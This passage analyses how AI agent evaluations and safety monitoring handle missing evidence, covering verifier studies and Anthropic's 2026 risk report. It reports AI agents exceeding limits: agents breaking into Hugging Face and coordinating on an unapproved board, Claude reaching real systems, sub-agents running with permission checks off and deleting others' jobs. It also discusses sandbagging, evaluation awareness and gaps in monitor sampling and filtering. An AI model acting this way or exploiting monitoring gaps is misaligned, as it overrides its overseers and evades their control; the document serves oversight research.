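Gao also ran 32 trials in small simulated workplaces, using one Qwen and one DeepSeek model. The agent had to close a support ticket with the right authority, issue a refund, or ask a document's owner a question before creating the document. In eight of the document trials, the owner never replied. Two of those ended early because of a software conflict, which left 30 complete trials.

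*AgentEval* compares a checker that applies the full contract with one that looks only at whether the agent reached the goal:

| Task | Complete runs | Full contract | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a ticket | 8 | 8 passes | 8 passes |
| Issue a refund | 8 | 8 passes | 8 passes |
| Create a document, owner replies | 8 | 7 passes, 1 violation | 7 passes, 1 violation |
| Create a document, owner silent | 6 | 1 violation, 5 unresolved | 6 violations |

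In the five unresolved runs, the agent asked its question and got no answer. The goal-only checker counted these runs as failures because no document existed. Under the full contract, what the agent had to produce depended on the owner's answer, so the checker could not determine whether the agent had failed. Better logging would not have helped, because the owner had not said what they wanted. Scoring these runs as failures would penalise the agent for waiting for permission.

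In one of the ticket runs, the agent first tried to close the ticket under the wrong name, and the software refused, so nothing changed. The agent then used the right name and succeeded. A checker that counted every logged request as a completed action would have wrongly reported a violation.

A separately written checker agreed with the full-contract verdicts on all 30 runs, but only after a correction. Its first version required a receipt for every action, even those the software had refused. Fixing this changed six decisions about whether a record was usable. Gao applied the fix to all the records and kept both versions, but the agreement would be stronger evidence if the checker had needed no changes after the runs.

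### A checker that may not abstain

Sauron, the verifier in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, has only two labels, MET and UNMET. Its instructions forbid the model to abstain, so a criterion that the evidence can't settle gets UNMET, with a missing-evidence marker and a note for a human reviewer. A criterion that never applies counts as met. For example, a report with no negative numbers satisfies a rule about how to format them. Sauron therefore merges "not observable" with violations and "not applicable" with passes, though the unresolved cases can be recovered from the marker.

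Researchers at Scale AI and the University of Arizona tested Sauron on 2,586 criteria from 100 runs of a simulated personal assistant. A typical criterion is that the user's savings goal is stored as $20,000. Human annotators had marked about 30% of the criteria as unmet. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as its model, Sauron found 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of its UNMET verdicts matched the human labels. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the next-best verifier.

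We can learn little from these figures about how well Sauron handles missing evidence. The human labels are also binary, and the scoring counts any abstention as an error, so a checker that correctly answered "cannot tell" would lose points. Most of Sauron's 65 disagreements with the annotators did not involve missing evidence. In 48 of the 65, Sauron applied a stricter reading of the criterion than the annotators did.

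The researchers also planted faults in 637 records and paired each with a clean control. For one kind of fault, they deleted a successful tool call and its result, then asked whether the call had occurred. The deletion simulates an agent that skipped the call, so the expected answer was UNMET. That answer is correct if the recorder never loses anything, but if it does lose calls, the same record should get "not observable". A checker that scores perfectly on this test would therefore blame the agent whenever the recorder dropped a required call.

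Before Sauron accepts that the agent never used a tool, a program checks every recorded call, because a text search with no matches is not enough. This prevents errors from careless searching but not from faulty recording, and the researchers acknowledge that Sauron depends on reliably recorded evidence.

Treating unresolved criteria as unmet is a cautious choice for a release gate. It is riskier in training, because an agent could lose reward for a logging fault. The researchers hope to use such verdicts as training rewards but have not yet tested Sauron in training.

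### Evidence about the wrong thing

A record can also contain convincing evidence from a different device, run or moment. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* describes a test at the payment company Ant Group in which a mechanical arm brings a phone near a payment terminal. The phone should then open a certain page. In all four groups of devices the researchers inspected, the automated judge had used a screenshot of the terminal to decide what the phone was showing.

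The effects differed by group. In one group, the judge returned a pass although the phone was showing its home screen. In another, the judge returned a failure although the phone was showing a relevant page. In a third, the judge gave a verdict even though the screenshot had failed and there was no evidence of what was on the screen.

To measure this kind of error, the researchers generated payment records in which different transactions reused the same identifiers. Each of 2,304 claims stated that a particular touch of the phone had led to a successful payment of a given amount. To check a claim, a judge had to follow the records from the touch, through the terminal and the payment system, to the phone's final screen. The correct verdict was a pass for 772 claims and a failure or "uncertain" for the other 1,532. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol without code tools.

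| Who linked the records | Who gave the verdict | False passes among 1,532 claims | Correct passes among 772 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 160 (10.4%) | 76.3% |
| Program | Model | 5 (0.3%) | 99.1% |
| Program | Program | 0 | 100% |

The model had the complete records and the written matching rules in both of its tests, so no evidence was missing. Most of its errors came from linking records incorrectly. In one example, two touches shared an identifier, and the model credited one touch's approved payment to the other, whose own payment had been declined. A refund checker could make the same mistake if it matched a supervisor's approval to the wrong customer's refund.

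The program's perfect score shows only that it followed its matching rules without error, because the correct answers came from those same rules. The researchers leave open whether the rules would match real payments correctly.

Their field test used 40 runs on real devices and 80 claims. A model extracted facts from the screenshots, and a program then judged the claims. The program agreed with the human reference labels on 95% of claims, including all seven marked uncertain, but wrongly passed three of the 53 claims that should not have passed. A model that read the evidence as text and had the full policy did about as well, with 96% agreement and two false passes. The researchers ran that comparison after the reference labels existed, because the model in their planned comparison had not received the policy. The field test therefore doesn't show that the program was better.

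Two of the three false passes came from a run in which an early setup step had reported failure. The program accepted the later screens, while the reviewers considered the device blocked. The 95% figure also includes many claims where the main task was to notice that a test had not properly taken place. Only one of the 20 payment claims had a reference label of "pass". The data are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

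Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, tested a similar problem in small computer networks. Each agent could configure and observe only one router, so a checker had to combine evidence from several routers to decide whether the network worked. The researchers prepared dossiers of evidence, altered some of them, and compared a baseline that read only the content with rules that also checked where each observation came from and whether anyone had changed the network since.

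| Evidence in the dossier | Did the network work? | Accepted by content alone | Accepted by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Yes | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| From the wrong router | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| A substituted record | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Out of date | No | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Current | No | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The content-only baseline reached the right conclusion about the network in the wrong-router and substituted cases, but only by luck, since the evidence did not support that conclusion. With out-of-date evidence, it accepted nine networks that had since broken. It rejected the same kind of broken network when the evidence was current, so it could detect a fault in the content but had no way to detect that the content was old.

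Checking file hashes alone can miss faults in the evidence. In *AgentEval*, Gao made 48 altered copies of the evidence from six runs. A checker that tested only whether the files matched their hashes accepted 36 copies whose files were internally consistent but no longer matched the run, the task specification or the checker version named in the assessment. A fuller check rejected all 48 without reporting any as a violation by the agent. Gao designed both the alterations and the check, so the result does not show how well the check would handle other faults.

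### Model judges and defects nobody told them about

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether language models would notice defects that the existing rules did not cover. They started with six clean dossiers and made four altered copies of each:

- one contained an outdated snapshot;
- one attributed output to a command that the dossier's contract didn't list;
- one included an observation that a later observation contradicted;
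- one presented a monitoring summary as raw output from a router.

Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, read each dossier three times without knowing which were altered. Both accepted all six clean dossiers and all 24 altered ones in every reading, so neither repeating the question nor asking the other model would have revealed the defects.

A rule checker accepted the six clean dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones. This comparison favours the rules, because the researchers wrote them for these four defects. All 24 altered dossiers had passed the system's ordinary rules. An operator who had not anticipated a defect would have had no rule to catch it, and no model in this test would have caught it either.

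The sample is also small. Even if the 24 altered dossiers were independent, zero detections would be compatible with a detection rate of up to about 12%, and they are not independent because they came from only six originals. Stronger models might do better than these two.

Sauron's results on planted faults look much better. The table gives the rates that *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* reports for several verifiers, all using GPT-5.6 Sol. "Full record" means the verifier received the complete log of the agent's actions as text.

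| Verifier | Evidence it could use | Faults detected | Clean controls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | The agent's final response | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric | Final response and full record | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | Final response and final state of the files and data | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf | The same, and full record | 74% | 7% |
| Sauron | Searches of the record and the final state | 97% | 2% |

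The stronger model may explain part of the difference from the network study, but the task was also easier in one respect. Each planted fault came with a criterion that pointed the verifier to it, such as whether a certain call had happened. The models in the network study had to notice without help that something about a dossier was wrong.

Sauron did less well on errors that agents had made by themselves than on planted faults. It was tested on TRAIL, a benchmark of 148 recorded runs in which people had labelled the location of each error and which of 21 kinds it was. In the larger part of the benchmark, Sauron found 73% of the labelled locations, but identified both the location and the kind of error for only 44%. The best competing results were 55% and 25%, each from a different verifier. Sauron's 97% score on planted faults is therefore a poor guide to how many unexpected errors it would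 find.

Access to the full record helped the other verifiers but did not make them compare sources. One kind of planted fault was a write that appeared in the log but never changed the stored data. Gandalf had both the log and the data, yet it flagged clean controls more often than faulty runs. Sauron, whose instructions tell the model to check the agent's claims against the stored data, caught every such fault without a false alarm.

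### What an agent's own report adds

Autorubric's first row in the table shows what a judge can learn from the agent's final response. Autorubric flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, so a flagged run was less likely to be faulty than an unflagged one. This is unsurprising, because many of the faults changed only the log or the stored data, and the same response can be true in one run and false in another. On the 2,586 human-labelled criteria, where an honest response often contains the answer, Autorubric did better, but its F1 was only 0.65.

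A record that software accepted the agent's commands has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues replayed 45 sequences of router commands, of which 32 produced a working network. A baseline that saw only the commands and their immediate results rejected all 45. It made no false passes, but an operator could not have used it to approve anything. For the same 45 sequences, observations collected from the routers after the changes allowed the researchers' system to accept exactly the 32 that worked.

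In an example from *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?*, a test required a screenshot to show a QR code. The saved result was "screenshot succeeded" and the status was PASS, but the image showed a menu with no QR code. The software had checked only that it took a screenshot, not what the screenshot showed. The same entry included a request for human review, so a careful reader could have found the problem, but someone who copied only the status would have reported a pass.

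For the refund agent, the statement "refund approved and issued" in the final message is like Autorubric's evidence, and a success code from the refund tool is like the accepted router commands. The success code is better evidence that money moved, but neither shows that a supervisor approved the refund.

### The same outcome with different amounts of evidence

A judge's accuracy matters less if the record cannot support a verdict. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) scores records on how well they can support one. His software checks for 12 kinds of information, such as the exact version of the model, the raw messages and tool calls, and who scored the run. Each kind gets 1 if it is present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, and the overall score is the average.

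| Record | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding session | Real, from a public dataset | 0.458 |
| Web research session | Real, from a public dataset | 0.458 |
| Log from Inspect, an evaluation tool | Real log, but with a stand-in for the model | 0.667 |
| Example log | Made by hand | 0.833 |

All four records look alike at a glance, since each shows that an agent finished a run and left a log someone could review. Their scores range from 0.458 to 0.833, but this range is weak evidence about real evaluations because the highest score belongs to the handmade example and the four runs involved different tasks. A closer comparison used two versions of the same conversation about a bill, both marked successful. The plain log scored 0.542, and the version with added details about the model and the scoring scored 0.667. Both of these logs were also artificial, and the single-author study involved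 no new model runs.

The average score can hide gaps in the evidence a claim depends on. The coding and web research sessions have the same score, but the coding session lacks any record of who or what scored it, while the web research session has gaps in its messages and tool calls. A refund log could have 11 of the 12 items and score 0.92, but it couldn't be used to check the refund rule if the missing item were the approvals. Solozobov's full design avoids this by using the lowest score among the items a claim depends on, but the released software reports the average.

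The average also includes credit for information that the record does not contain. One of the 12 items is the purpose of the evaluation, which the operator enters when running the software. Another is the report's statement of its limits. The coding session got full marks for three items, only one of which came from its log.

A separate part of the software checks whether a safety monitor examined the actions that needed monitoring. In one handmade example, the log shows that a monitor scored only one of three risky steps, missing a money transfer and a record deletion. The software blocks the release and lists both missed steps. A report with only the label "monitored" would have been the same whether the monitor scored one step or all three.

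### Dividing the work between rules and models

Fixed rules did well in these experiments when a question had an exact answer, such as which router an observation came from or which payment belongs to which touch. The rules don't need special software, since an ordinary database query gave the same verdict as Ant Group's program on all 2,304 claims. In the network test of sources and dates, Zhang and colleagues found that adding a model to the rules changed none of the 45 decisions.

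But rules can't judge whether a passage of ordinary language supports a claim. In the τ-bench runs described earlier, users often gave permission in ordinary messages, which a search of tool names missed completely. Sauron's tests suggest that a model can help here if the question is narrow. One model call receives a single claim and its cited passage, and decides whether the passage fully supports the claim. Removing this step lowered F1 by 0.03 on a set of 860 criteria. Removing the mechanical checks made no difference, because the model also handled exact claims well and the set contained few of them. The models that missed every altered dossier had a much broader task, which may be one reason they did worse.

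A refund checker could divide the work in the same way. A program would find the messages sent from a supervisor's account before the refund and match them to the request. A model would then decide only whether a message gives permission, and would have to quote the words it relied on. If the model found no permission and the program could not confirm that the message log was complete, the verdict would be "not observable".

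A model should not be able to approve a task that a programmed rule has rejected. In the system built by Zhang and colleagues, a model reads the evidence after the agents have changed the network. The model can stop the system from accepting the task as complete, but it cannot get the task accepted if the evidence fails a rule. This protects against a model that approves too easily, but only for defects that a rule covers. When a reviewer finds a new kind of defect, the operator should therefore add a rule for it and plant the defect in a test record to confirm that the rule works.

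## How AI developers and evaluators report what they could not observe

AI companies and outside evaluators usually state their verdicts in sentences rather than fixed labels. They write that they found no evidence of a danger, that they showed it to be absent, that they cannot rule it out, or that their test cannot measure it. These statements are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence.

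### Four statements and the support they need

Suppose the operator of the refund agent writes an annual report, and X is an unapproved refund above $500.

| Statement | What the operator needs behind it |
|---|---|
| "We found no evidence of X" | The share of runs searched, and how often the search finds an X that is there |
| "We showed that X is absent" | Complete records, so that no possible history of the year contains an X |
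| "We cannot rule X out" | A possible history that contains an X and fits the records |
| "Our test cannot measure X" | A reason why the test would give the same result with or without an X |

An operator who searched half of the year's runs for X and found nothing could truthfully write either "we found no evidence of X" or "we cannot rule X out." Readers would probably take the first as good news and the second as a warning. The choice of phrase matters less if the operator also reports the search's coverage and sensitivity, because readers can then estimate how likely it is that X occurred even though the search found nothing.

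"We cannot rule X out" is true whether the probability of X is one in a million or one in two, so evaluators who write this also need to estimate the probability, or at least name the missing evidence. If a test cannot measure X, repeating it won't help, and the operator needs a different test.

### What share of activity Anthropic's monitors read

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. The first threat in the report is "misalignment in high-stakes settings", which includes a model sabotaging safety research or hiding backdoors in code. Anthropic argues that this risk is low partly because the company would notice such behavior. Other Claude models read transcripts of its internal AI use after the fact, a practice called offline monitoring.

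One monitor reads only completions, the text a model generates, and another also reads the prompts. The table is based on passages quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the document. A scaffold is the software that lets a model act as an agent, and extended thinking is reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
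|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from the most common agent scaffolds | Completion | All |
| Other completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and completion | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

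According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds reaches the second monitor at some point. The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. Both monitors cover most but not all internal users. Anthropic excludes some non-coding use, though it logs most of that.

No single coverage figure can summarise this arrangement, because the chance of catching misconduct depends on where it happens and how many requests it takes. If Anthropic samples requests independently at 0.2%, the monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of reading a single harmful request. For a campaign of 1,000 requests, the chance of reading at least one is about 86%, but the monitor would still have to recognise the campaign from the requests it read.

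Anthropic relies on a similar argument. As thezvi paraphrases it, a model would have to think about a catastrophic plan so often that the monitors would catch it at least once. thezvi doubts this, partly because such thoughts might look like the milder misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. The argument is also weaker if a model can tell which requests the monitors will read. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough situational awareness could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring, and that the system has simple ways to disable monitoring. It describes the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

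Anthropic asked its models to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, and none named these weaknesses. That is some evidence that a cooperative model would not know about them. It is much weaker evidence about a model that intended to use them, because such a model would have a reason not to reveal them.

A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in February and March attacking the monitoring pipeline and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

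The shares in the table describe the system up to July. Anthropic had said in an earlier risk assessment that it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had expanded offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use involving its frontier models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

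### Why a flag rate does not describe the whole pipeline

Even if the monitors read everything, an outsider would still need to know what happens to a transcript after a monitor flags it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that outsiders cannot assess the overall effectiveness of offline monitoring at Anthropic or OpenAI from the figures the companies publish. GovAI knows of no other AI company that has published anything about its offline monitoring.

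Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which serve as positive controls. These attacks are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often a monitor flags such transcripts but not how often they reach a human reviewer, which can be less often because later filters can discard them.

The difference can be large. In this example, only the 25% comes from Anthropic's figures, and the other rates are invented:

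| Step | Rate at this step | Attacks remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the transcript | 25% | 250 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 225 |
| The filter keeps it | 40% | 90 |
| The human reviewer escalates it | 80% | 72 |

A company that published only the flag rate would report 90%, while the pipeline as a whole would catch 7.2% of attacks.

The August risk report appears to supply part of what GovAI found missing. According to thezvi, Anthropic's second-stage filter cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. Anthropic's researchers review about 50 flagged transcripts a week by hand. Without the filter, they would face about 9,000 a week, assuming nearly all of those 50 are false alarms and the same factor holds in daily use.

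thezvi thinks the losses would be acceptable if the filter dropped true positives at random, since a model that kept misbehaving would still be caught. They would be a real problem if the filter always dropped the same kind of attack. An average survival rate cannot distinguish these two situations, so a company would have to report the rate separately for each kind of attack.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. A monitor could flag every transcript they flagged and still miss all subtle misbehaviour.

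GovAI asks companies to publish the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the fraction of those that reviewers escalate. An outsider could multiply the three to get the kind of total shown in the table. GovAI also asks for the delay between an attack and its detection, because an offline monitor reviews actions only after they happen. These figures would apply to real attacks only if the synthetic ones resembled them, so GovAI's last recommendation is to make the synthetic attacks realistic. This recommendation is the hardest to verify because nobody has a collection of real sabotage attempts for comparison.

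### An agent that left no record

The post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident from the report that Anthropic's monitors could not have detected. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use, and its offline monitors did not cover it. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs that people had submitted to the cluster. People discovered the incident only because the jobs were missing.

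Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted others by mistake, but acknowledges that it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Even without a log, the missing jobs establish that the deletion happened. The agent's reason is "not observable", because a mistake and deliberate sabotage could have left the cluster in the same state.

Anthropic's threat model covers intentional harm but not honest mistakes, so without seeing the agent's reasoning, the company can't be sure whether the incident falls under the risk it was rating.

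The incident also does not show how often unmonitored agents misbehave. It was discovered because the damage was obvious, and an agent that had quietly copied a file might have left nothing to notice. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission checks. At the time of the report, its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

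### Eleven months without a classifier

Anthropic also runs classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic from the outside vendors who supply human feedback on its models. During that time, about 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the most serious disclosure in the document, more serious than the changed misalignment rating that most of the press led with.

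The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their flags, so the log for vendor traffic looked the same as if the classifiers had run and found nothing. Comparing the number of exchanges classified with the number that took place would have revealed the fault on the first day.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the transcripts it had retained. The search flagged 62 transcripts, excluding those from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to elicit dangerous answers. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62. Readers need to know what share of the 133 million exchanges Anthropic had retained, and how often Sonnet 5 detects misuse, to judge how much this result shows.

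Anthropic adds that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. If so, the search could be more sensitive than its performance on single exchanges suggests. A classifier that recognised only 20% of harmful exchanges would miss all 30 exchanges of a long project about 0.1% of the time if its misses were independent. But they might not be, since someone who disguised every request in the same way could get all 30 past it.

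In February, Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons "very low". At the time, it believed that a safeguard was running on traffic where it was switched off. After discovering the error, Anthropic reclassified the February risk as "low" in the August report.

### The Hugging Face incident and the search for others

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes models that became focused on solving the evaluation and tried to access information about it. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A checker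 that assumed the agents were isolated and judged each run separately could have missed the coordination, even if every run was fully recorded.

The incident led Anthropic to review its past evaluations, and it found that Claude models had also broken into real systems. In evaluations built by an outside partner, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. thezvi objects that Anthropic's case for low risk assumes the company would notice serious misbehaviour, yet it noticed these incidents only when trouble at a competitor prompted it to look.

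Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. It had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. After the first scan, Anthropic could have accurately reported that it had examined all 141,000 transcripts, but that total left out the set containing the fourth incident.

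Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful positive control, but four is a small sample. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and at 95% confidence the miss rate could be as high as 53%. All four came from evaluations built by the same partner, so the result may not extend to other settings, such as training environments. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search. Adding planted incidents of other kinds would have made "no others" a stronger result with little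 extra work.

Members of the US Congress took up the matter because the two companies' disclosures differed so much. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar noted that OpenAI had published a full technical report on 26 August, quarantined the research model involved in its incident, and put its largest planned training run on hold while it validated safeguards. The office asked whether Anthropic would publish a comparably detailed report on its first three incidents, including a complete timeline and METR's full findings. It called Anthropic's unwillingness to provide information members had already requested "deeply concerning".

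### Tests that a model may recognise or outgrow

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would elsewhere. It may also "sandbag", or deliberately perform badly, for instance to hide a dangerous capability. Kumari reports that Anthropic considers it possible that its models recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and acknowledges that its measurements of this are imperfect. More logging would not solve the problem, because even a complete transcript of such a test can provide little evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

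Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments, which test whether a model has harmful tendencies. thezvi replies that it would undermine them most if the model were dangerous, because a dangerous model would have the strongest reason to behave well under observation. Suppose an assessment exposes 90% of misaligned models that don't recognise it and 10% of those that do. If the initial chance that a model is misaligned is 5%, a clean result lowers it to about 0.5% if the model would not have recognised the test, but only to about 4.5% if it would have recognised it.

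Besides these assessments, Anthropic draws on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed adversarially. It also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning something harmful without mentioning it in their written reasoning. But the evidence for this also comes largely from evaluations, so a model that hid its abilities in tests would weaken both this argument and the one based on the assessments. Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities among the report's limitations and notes that many of its other claims would fail if the models had them.

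A test can also become uninformative when a model solves nearly all of it, because a near-perfect score doesn't distinguish a model that is just good enough for the test from one that is far better. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says this has happened to the company's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Anthropic kept its rating for this risk at "low", but with less conviction than before.

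Anthropic also introduced a harder test, CoBench, which asks a model to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. It excludes problems that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could reliably diagnose. Anthropic's most capable internal model scored 62.8%, and the company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%, so the test can still measure improvement. The 85% threshold is a matter of judgement, and diagnosing solved problems is only one part of research.

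### What the gaps did to the risk rating

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, including one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had run one challenge 122 times with several models, which it had deliberately given internet access. Ten runs led to 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when the report came out.

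Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" but that it chose "low" because uncertainty had increased. It gave the same reason in the system card (technical description) of two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Changing a rating before reading the transcripts is a sensible way to treat missing evidence, because waiting would have left the more favourable rating in place by default.

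Monitoring coverage is much more loosely connected to the rating. The security blog post states that all the cyber incidents behind the change happened on traffic that Anthropic samples at 0.2%, though this is hard to reconcile with AISI's own tests. Either way, a reader cannot work out how much the rating should change when monitors read 0.2% of some traffic instead of 25%. thezvi doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and leans towards "medium" on the same evidence.

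METR later reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes their verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. Such a review can test whether the conclusions follow from the evidence Anthropic describes, but not whether the monitors read the traffic they were supposed to read. A financial auditor who had only the company's own account would have grounds to disclaim an opinion.

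Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose this and state that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed during the publication process. That settles whether Anthropic used these rights on this review, but readers never see a review that a company has vetoed. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has blocked one, and a company could remove the doubt by announcing each outside review when it commissions it. METR expects different terms for future work, after Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators.
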